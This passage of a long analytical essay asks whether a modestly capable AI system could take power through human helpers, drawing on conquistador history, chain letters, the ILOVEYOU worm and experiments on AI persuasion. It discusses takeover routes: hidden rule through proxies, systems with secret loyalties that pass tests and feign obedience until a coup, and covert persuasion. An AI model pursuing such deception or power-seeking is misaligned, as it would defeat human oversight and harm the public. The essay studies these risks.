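| Charismatic leader, personalised | The same, with a different appeal to each of a great many people | People may fall into about a hundred types, so further tailoring would add little |
| Hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands | Hypnosis seems to work only on people who are willing and suggestible |
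| Complete control | Anything their bodies can do | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, and a conversation carries too little information to steer one |

The scale's author would be surprised if any system got beyond personalised charisma. That seems a reasonable guess, but the server room plan requires only the ordinary human level, because the company pays people to do unremarkable work. The site manager would sign the lease even if Caplan were completely right about his ten words.

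Prisons give a better reason to doubt how much ordinary persuasion can achieve. Prisoners are as intelligent as other people and have years to work on their guards, yet they generally don't talk their way out. An institution that tries can evidently secure an exit against human-level persuasion. But a prisoner has to win over one of a few trained guards, whereas an AI system on the internet can choose from millions of people who have no reason to expect an attempt to persuade them.

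A plan to control a state needs followers as well as employees. Critics of takeover scenarios point out that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won loyalty through personal presence, speeches and past achievements. It isn't clear how a program could do this by text or video. It could use a front man, but then it would depend on him for everyone else's loyalty. If it relied on money instead, the authorities could freeze its accounts. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that followers will be easy to find, but notes that religions have had great trouble converting adults, who already hold competing beliefs. Most religions have grown through high birth rates, military conquest or adoption.

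Defenders of the scenarios reply that people without an official title have often ruled through others. The officials they relied on rebelled in some cases but not in others. This shows that a hidden ruler is possible, though human ones usually started with family, friends or a place at court.

It is also unclear where an AI system would learn to manage large numbers of people, a skill that takes humans years to learn and that many intelligent people never become good at. The usual answer is fair for a general system but doesn't work for a narrow one. The argument is that a system can learn from the whole internet and from conversations with millions of users, and that a system good at unfamiliar tasks should be able to learn this one. If it can't, it hardly counts as generally intelligent.

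### Whether people would do as the plan needs

Helpers can also agree to a task and then do it badly, or do something else. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus calls this "friction", a term from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans meet friction. The machine in these stories depends on people for every physical act, yet it has no serious trouble getting them to do what it wants.

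His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and depended on informants, spies and senior officers to tell him how the Ukrainians would respond. They told him what he wanted to hear, and he was too far from events to notice. An AI system that knows the world mainly through its helpers' reports has the same weakness, and intelligence can only partly make up for it when all the information is wrong.

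Yet Putin did get an army to cross the border, and the invasion had terrible effects even though it went badly wrong by his own standards. So friction is a better reason to doubt that an AI system would achieve its aims than to doubt that it could do a great deal of damage.

People also learn to cheat the machines that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to set off price surges. Much of the internet's advertising economy depends on fake users who produce fake clicks, and a system that paid strangers for clicks or photographs would attract many fake users and clicks too. Elkus adds that people would have their own deceptive software to use against the system.

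He also asks why public health authorities, with far more knowledge and staff than any conspirator, failed to get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. But masks work best when nearly everybody wears one, whereas the server room needs three people, any of whom can be replaced. Friction should be a much bigger problem for a system that has to keep a whole population compliant. Elkus concedes that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

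### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman argue that extra ability helps less and less as a plan gets longer. They compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate models do much better than simple ones over a few days but lose most of their advantage further ahead. The future of a company or a country depends on how many people react, so past some point the most sophisticated planner does no better than someone with a few sensible rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI system with long-term plans would also be competing against people with their own AI engineers and advisers.

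Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations. Among Swedish men, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and mayors about 0.6. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

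They offer these figures as a reason to doubt that superior intelligence would let an AI system take control. The figures also suggest that a person can direct a large organisation without exceptional intelligence, and the rival argument depends on this. Like other human examples, they are not evidence that a narrow system could do the same. The tests also don't measure whatever social skill or luck made someone a chief executive.

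One reader objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. That would be a fair objection to a claim of certainty, but they claim only that such a strategy is unlikely. They also doubted that developers could easily train systems with rewards that arrive only after many steps. That doubt is dated, as they wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, but their argument from unpredictability doesn't depend on it.

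Some delays come from the work itself. Lockheed Martin took about fifteen years to get the F-35 fighter from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Strangers hired online could not build a new kind of factory in a few months, no matter who or what directed them, because they would need special equipment, materials and repeated tests. A superintelligence might need fewer tests. With a system of only human ability directing them, the helpers would probably take about as long as people usually do, and the system would have to avoid exposure for all of that time.

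### Whether ability turns into power

If power comes mostly from authority and trust, as Patel argues, a system could become far better at its work without becoming more powerful. He notes that developers currently improve AI systems by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with how politicians gain power. He expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary capitalist competition, and doesn't expect a single AI system to outthink everyone. A reader of Patel's essay asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence may still help people gain power, even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

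The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in an article that argues for treating AI as a normal technology. In passages quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say that power, not intelligence, is what matters for AI's effects. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they reject the view that a more capable system more or less inevitably becomes a more powerful one. They look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation.

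They also think human persuaders are already close to the limit set by the unpredictability of other people, so they predict that AI systems will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It says that someone who had never left their native village could hardly have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. That is a good reason not to be confident about the limit, though it doesn't show that AI systems will go far beyond the human level. In any case, the prediction covers only requests that go against people's interests, so it doesn't apply to the site manager, whose wages make his job worth doing.

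AI Futures Project's stronger reply on institutions is that AI systems often get past them without anyone making a decision. The organization cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal choice by a hospital, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A doctor who asks an AI system for a second opinion because it is useful and easy to reach gives it some influence, but no authority.

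The distinction between ability and power is a problem for the claim that a superintelligence would automatically get its way, but much less of one for the argument about modest systems, because that argument depends on the same distinction.

### Ruling through people who can refuse

A system that overcame all these difficulties and controlled a state through its officials would still need people to run the power stations, repair the servers and grow food for everyone else who works for it. If they stopped working, the system would stop too, so it would have to keep their cooperation or replace them.

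An AI system that holds power through people has to keep paying, deceiving or frightening them, or govern well enough that they don't mind cooperating. Human dictators have managed this for decades, so it is possible. But relying on people limits what the system can do with its power, since soldiers and engineers who put up with a great deal may still refuse to help build something that would obviously harm them. The system could instead have people build the robots that would replace them, but if its abilities were modest, it would have to wait for human engineers to work out how.

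Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the same dependence and finds the danger in its disappearance. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society and gives many people a chance to refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader do without them. Forethought, a research organisation, names three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
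- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which pass their tests and later help to carry out a coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI systems that are exceptionally good at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking.

When a plan works through people, each additional helper might refuse or talk. If each of 200 helpers has a 2% chance of talking, a leader who replaces them all with loyal machines removes that risk. Forethought makes this point about weapons development, which AI systems could do without human workers who might blow the whistle.

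However, the need for human cooperation may be a weaker check than it sounds. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Most people didn't have to help, as long as they didn't interfere. Strikes and civil disobedience can still bring down a new ruler who needs the strikers' labor, but they may achieve nothing against one who has machines to replace it.

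A plan that works through people could also lead to one that no longer needs them. Forethought considers a leader who stages a successful coup with AI systems that he wrongly believes are loyal to him, and the systems later seize power for themselves. The leader unknowingly acts as their proxy. He does most of what the systems would otherwise have to persuade people to do, including replacing the soldiers and officials who might have refused, while the systems mainly have to seem obedient until he has finished. But Forethought assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power and can also do physical work, so this scenario doesn't show that a system of modest ability could do the same.

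## Historical cases: conquerors, political leaders and messages that spread themselves

A few people have taken over whole states with hardly any followers of their own, and writers on AI risk often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, adds the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. He argues that in all three cases a small force won with only somewhat better weapons and diplomacy than its opponents had. He was answering the view that an AI system could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

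### Three small forces

According to Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and over 200,000 people lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought some of the local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés then took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him.

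Cortés had no permission to do any of this. The governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and added the survivors to his army. By the time he got back, the city was rising against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting that followed. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards murdered him, while Spanish accounts blame stones thrown by his own people. The Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés besieged the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his army. The city fell in August.

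Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending. He got a meeting with the victor, Atahualpa, by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. For months he gave orders to the empire through his captive. Eventually Pizarro killed Atahualpa and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his followers lost heart. Spanish control wasn't complete until 1572. Manco Inca's rebellion shows how badly the principal-agent problem can turn out, since a puppet needs authority over his people to be useful and can use that authority to raise an army.

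In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by holding its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that he completed the plan by 1513. Albuquerque still won a remarkable amount with so few men. He also had local help from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who urged him to attack Goa and joined in.

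Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons can explain all this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he adds that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped the Spaniards out several times.

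Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor is strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas, and Atahualpa's people apparently didn't expect a guest to kidnap their emperor. An AI system might therefore need no greater advantage over its opponents than these commanders had. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers become the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to suppress the rest.

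The conquests support the claim that taking over a state doesn't require superior intelligence, since nothing suggests that the conquistadors were more intelligent than the emperors they captured. But they did have better weapons and more relevant experience. Kokotajlo concedes that an AI system presumably wouldn't have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that an advantage in intelligence might make up for this. The argument would then depend on the superior ability it was supposed to do without. A system could perhaps learn enough from histories of other people's coups, but the conquistadors' experience was mostly first-hand or recent, and it is hard to say how much of it could be learned from a written account.

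### What the local allies wanted

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you, partly by defeating your rivals and partly by looking like the claimant everyone else will end up obeying. You can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Historians tend to give those allies a larger part. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that Cortés was a less exceptional commander than his legend suggests, that his methods were already routine among Spaniards in the Americas, and that local warriors greatly outnumbered the Spaniards who fought beside them. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk draws on the book to point out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other, looked for allies against each other, and tried to keep the strongest local power in check. The Tlaxcalans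 fought Cortés before they joined him. They had reason to see a few hundred well-armed foreigners as people who might help defeat an old enemy, and they may have been using Cortés as much as he was using them.

Cortés didn't have to make the Tlaxcalans want to destroy Tenochtitlan. Similarly, an AI system that found two groups already in conflict could offer one of them money or information, and the group would supply its own motives. But allies like these help only with what they already want to do. The Spaniards did eventually break their treaties and take control of the whole region, but slowly. For years they worked through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and Tlaxcala kept a favoured status. Anyone with an unusual goal would have found taking control of the region much harder than destroying Tenochtitlan.

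The closest historical parallel to an AI system that backs human proxies may be the East India Company in Bengal. In 1757, the Company's commander Robert Clive, with about 3,000 men, faced an army many times larger at Plassey. He won largely because he had promised the throne to one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back. Bengal then had a ruler who owed his position to the Company. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who built up his own army and was at war with the Company within three years. A patron can therefore gain a state by backing the right man at the right moment, but the Company had to fight another war with its own soldiers to keep Bengal.

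### Disease, failed expeditions and help from home

Several readers objected to Kokotajlo that European diseases were the main reason the Spaniards won. He replies that smallpox reached Mexico only with the force that came to arrest Cortés, when Cortés already held the emperor captive. He adds that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought very hard. Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. If disease mattered more than that, he would make only the narrower claim that a tiny group with moderate advantages can dominate a much larger region in times of general disruption.

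The narrower conclusion seems safer for Peru, where an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so started the civil war that Pizarro encountered. But disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. According to Kokotajlo, Albuquerque had no civil war to exploit either. However, his case is also the least like a takeover, which weakens the argument. He wanted ports rather than empires, and he had better ships for attacking them.

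Kokotajlo may have chosen only the successful cases. He replies that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that there weren't many failures. Asked about failures after his talk, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

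Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers decisive. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men, more than Cortés had started with. He spent three years marching through what is now the southern United States and seized local chiefs as hostages, but he conquered nothing that lasted and died on the way. Francisco de Montejo, one of Cortés's captains, needed about twenty years to subdue part of the Yucatán. Neither found an emperor whose capture would give him command of millions of people. The method evidently worked best where there was already a hierarchy that an outsider could take over from the top. Modern states and companies have hierarchies too, though most can replace a captured leader faster than the Incas could.

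Kokotajlo says that Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements but used nowhere near their full strength in these wars. He calls the conquests examples of "non-state entities conquering states". The description fits Cortés, who was disobeying orders, although Kokotajlo allows that claiming to speak for a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. It fits Albuquerque less well, because he governed Portugal's possessions in India from 1509 and commanded the king's fleets.

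One reader asked why small groups don't take over countries like this today, and suggested that a leading power might punish them if they tried. The Aztecs had no outside power that could rescue them.

### Whether leaders are unusually intelligent

We have no intelligence test score for Cortés, but the Swedish and Finnish armed forces have for decades tested nearly every young man in their countries, including some who later ran companies or went into politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) links the Swedish scores to records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office. The figures that Barak and Edelman cite come from this study. The conscripts, mostly aged 18, took a written test of problem solving and of numerical, verbal, spatial and technical understanding. The army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9, on which each step is half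 a standard deviation.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same kind of records for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The table's figures for politicians come from Dal Bó and colleagues, and the others are derived from the average scores that Adams and colleagues report. One standard deviation corresponds to 15 IQ points.

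| Group of Swedish men | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the population |
|---|---|
| Chief executives of small companies (assets under 100 million kronor) | 0.45 |
| Mayors | 0.68 |
| Lawyers | 0.78 |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 |
| Engineers | 1.02 |
| Chief executives of the largest companies (assets over 10 billion kronor) | 1.04 |
| Doctors | 1.21 |

People with power over others score above average on cognitive tests, and those in higher positions score higher, but an average mayor is only about 10 IQ points above the average man. Family advantage doesn't explain most of the difference. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their brothers, and the gap in cognitive scores was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

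Other qualities matter at least as much as cognitive ability. Army psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and rated their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Adams and colleagues found that this rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive score did. The median head of one of the largest companies scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability and 92 per cent on the psychologists' rating. An extra centimetre of height was worth about as much as 0.9 IQ points in the selection of chief executives.

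Their figures also show how far ability is from being enough. Only 148 of the roughly 1.27 million men ran one of the largest companies, and half of these 148 came from the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. That gives the following chances of getting such a job:

- for a man in the top 17 per cent, 74 ÷ 216,000, or about 1 in 2,900
- for a man in the other 83 per cent, 74 ÷ 1,053,000, or about 1 in 14,000

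High ability makes a man about five times as likely to head a large company, but the chance is still very small. For every man who headed one, there were more than 100 other managers who had a better combination of cognitive score, psychologists' rating and height than the median head and never reached that position during the study. About one in twenty of the 148 heads had a cognitive score below the average man's.

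Finland's results look similar. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues found that candidates in local elections scored higher than the population on tests of reasoning and personality, and that the winners scored higher still. Local politicians scored about the same as people in highly skilled occupations. National politicians scored slightly higher than them in cognitive ability and considerably higher on the personality traits.

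Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that ability rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above average. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. Linköping University (2023) says in its summary that differences in prestige among top occupations, including member of parliament, were also unrelated to cognitive ability. However, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that in Finnish data the link between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. Earnings are only a rough guide to power, as Swedish mayors earn much less than chief executives with the same ability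 scores.

A system that had to match a typical mayor or chief executive would therefore need to be good, but no better than many ordinary professionals. This is probably the best evidence that history and statistics can offer on how much intelligence is needed, though winning a Swedish election or a promotion is very different from seizing power against resistance. Neither the scores nor the conquests help show whether that intelligence must be general, because all of these people had general intelligence.

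### Chain letters

To find cases without general intelligence, we have to look at things that aren't people at all. In the spring of 1935, a chain letter swamped the post office in Denver and then spread across the United States. It carried a list of six names. The recipient was to send a dime to the person at the top, cross that name off, add his own at the bottom and post copies to five friends. If nobody broke the chain, his name would reach the top in

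5⁶ = 15,625 letters,

which would bring him 1,562 dollars and 50 cents. For each of those 15,625 people to get the same reward, the chain would have to reach another 5⁶ people apiece, or about 244 million in all, nearly twice the population of the country.

The letter got a large number of people to do a little work and give up some money, although it couldn't think or identify its readers. Writing it took intelligence and an understanding of people, but after that it only had to be copied to reach more of them.

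Changes made in copying can also help a letter spread, even if nobody intends them to. Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma collected 33 versions of a chain letter that promised good luck to those who passed it on and misfortune to those who didn't, and in 2003 they published a family tree of its changes. People had miscopied names and sums of money, and added or dropped whole sentences. A change that made people more likely to pass the letter on would become more common, whether or not it served the original author's purpose. If the author had wanted the letter to recruit for a political party, a copyist who left out the party's name would have defeated that purpose without slowing the letter's spread. Chatbot personas may spread in much the same way when they get users to post text that others can use to recreate them.

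### The ILOVEYOU worm

On 4 May 2000, people around the world began to receive an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment that looked like a text file but was really a small program. When someone opened it on a Windows computer, it overwrote some of their files and, if they used Microsoft Outlook, emailed itself to everyone in their address book. A program that spreads between computers like this is called a worm. By 8 May the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security organisation at Carnegie Mellon University, had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites. This counts only reported cases, so the true number was certainly higher. Estimates in the tens of millions are common, but their source is rarely clear.

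The worm ran only when somebody opened the attachment, because it used no security flaw that would have let it run by itself. Enough people opened it for the worm to spread, because the message came from a person they knew and appeared to say something they wanted to hear.

Whether such a message spreads depends on how many new recipients open it for each one who has already done so. Call this number R. If every opened copy goes to 50 addresses, and 4 per cent of the people there open it, then

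R = 50 × 0.04 = 2

and the number of newly affected computers doubles with every round. One copy leads to 2, then 4, and after 20 rounds to about a million. Now suppose that only 1 per cent open it. R falls to 0.5, and a thousand initial victims lead to 500 more, then 250, and so on, until the worm dies out after about 2,000 in total. With an R of 2, the message fails with 24 people out of every 25 and still reaches a million. By human standards it is a terrible persuader. (Real address books overlap, so the growth slows down well before everyone has received a copy.)

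A similar threshold may apply to conquest. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk suggested, and Kokotajlo agreed, that once each conquered group helps you to win the next, the size of your empire depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large your advantage was. However, the worm sent everybody the same message, while Cortés had to strike a different bargain with each city, and some of his allies deserted him halfway through.

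The worm was easy to stop because every copy had the same subject line. Once administrators knew it, they could block them all with one filter, and a single news report could warn millions of people. The worm couldn't change its subject line by itself, but other people soon released versions with new ones, including one that posed as a receipt for a Mother's Day order.

It still did a lot of damage, and large organisations, including the British Parliament, shut down their email to contain it. So if harm comes from the spread itself, or from one simple act that many people repeat, causing it requires neither general intelligence nor even modest ability. This is an exception to the claim that plans carried out through people require a broad range of abilities, but it covers only plans with one step.

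Suppose instead that a message had to lead people through five acts, each of which depended on the one before, and that 4 per cent of those who completed one act went on to the next. Out of a million recipients, the number who completed all five would be

1,000,000 × 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.1

so most likely nobody would. A human organiser gets much better odds because she can answer questions, drop a step that isn't working and concentrate on the people who seem willing. A fixed message can't do any of this.

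Onel de Guzman, a young computing student in Manila, wrote the ILOVEYOU worm to steal passwords so that he could get online without paying. He designed it to download a second program from a Philippine internet provider's website, and that program would collect passwords and email them to him. After the provider took the program down, the worm kept spreading but had no way to find another site.

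## Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades

Unlike a chain letter or a worm, a chatbot can answer questions and change its approach when the first one fails. In the best-known early test of what that might achieve, which began in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried, over about two hours of text chat, to persuade another player to let him out. The other player had money at stake and only had to keep refusing. By his own account, Yudkowsky won three of five games. The players agreed to keep the transcripts secret, so nobody else can check whether he found an argument that would work on a real guard or only in a game. Even with public transcripts, five games with volunteers and a human persuader would be weak evidence of how well an AI could persuade people.

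More recent experiments have used real AI systems and thousands of participants.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered the designs before collecting data.

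In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a human or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political, which let the researchers subtract any change that would have happened anyway. For example, if the final rating averaged 54 after persuasion and 41 in the control group, the effect would be 13 percentage points (pp).

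| Human persuaders | Incentives and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 extra for the top 10 per cent | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople, the best of 1,154 in a tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 extra per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, similar bonuses and prizes, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
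| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' effect was about 13 pp in each comparison, so random laypeople achieved roughly a third of it and elite debaters two thirds. The debaters had also chosen the positions by vote, picking the ones they expected to argue best. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups who talked to humans. Even the best individual humans seem to have been less persuasive than the AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 pp, compared with an average of 13.9 pp for the AI systems.

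The conditions somewhat favoured the AI systems. Debaters train to speak rather than type, and canvassers presumably do most of their work in person. The chat platform also blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers.

### The same AI at human typing speed

The researchers then tried to close the gap by training the human debaters. Forty-three came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, look up which of their old conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 pp.

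Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response time, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

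At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good debater who had studied for eight hours. That is impressive, but it isn't superpersuasion. Both sides now had about 50 words per message, so the AI should have kept some of its lead if it had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. This is only a correlation, and slowing the AI also made people feel somewhat less understood. But their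 ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much.

Adding more claims probably has diminishing returns. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of about 4 percentage points. If another tripling added the same amount, the next 4 points would take more than 110 claims, and few people would read that many.

The answer to the level question depends on whether speed counts as superior ability. Karnofsky's 300 million copies raise a similar problem. A campaign office with a dozen researchers and a file of prepared answers might match much of what the AI did, but one person can't. An AI system can also hold thousands of these conversations at once.

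### Model size, training and prompts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system becomes more persuasive only when its other abilities also improve. If so, a narrow persuader would be hard to build. The study covered 76,977 British participants, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest were among the leading models of early 2025.

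| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

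The second and third rows are forms of post-training, which is further work on a model after it has learned from a very large body of text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting by up to 27 per cent. Scale had a steady effect among models given the same post-training, but the researchers found no reliable effect of scale among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

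Personalisation had surprisingly little effect on persuasion, never adding more than 1 percentage point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some cases their age, gender and politics as well. The small effect is further evidence that the AI systems weren't persuading people through insight into individuals.

The most relevant result for a narrow system concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. Its effect was about 6 percentage points. The researchers then had it write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model (a reward model) chose the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. That raised the effect to about 9 percentage points, matching the older GPT-4o, which was trained with roughly 50 times as much computation.

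This result does not cleanly separate persuasion from scale, because the small model wrote the replies but a large one judged them. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained further on 56,283 persuasive conversations. Training the small model directly on successful conversations gave no clear improvement. Even without help, though, the small model's effect of 6 pp was in the same range as the effects of the laypeople in the later study, although the two studies used different issues. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models more persuasive, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) in environments built from datasets of human persuasion, which are a less demanding test than talking to the public.

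A system can persuade about as well as an ordinary person while being much worse than that person at planning or managing. It is less clear whether it could do so without a broad range of abilities. Even Llama 3.1 8B can discuss hundreds of political issues, which makes it far broader than a chess engine like Stockfish. A system that promotes only one cause would need less breadth, because a good fact sheet on that cause might supply most of its claims.

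AI can persuade people even when many of its claims are inaccurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, and nearly 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, though it didn't clearly make it less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

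### Signatures, donations and advice

Getting people to act may be harder than changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a topic such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, and were instructed to hide that they were doing so. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page and submitted their name and email address.

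Compared with a chat about something neutral, a persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. At the higher rate, about one in five conversations produces a signature that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In the first experiment, persuaded participants also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Persuasion worked less well when the request took effort. When participants could raise money by clicking up to 100 times, those who had the persuasive conversation made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and that result depended heavily on a single petition.

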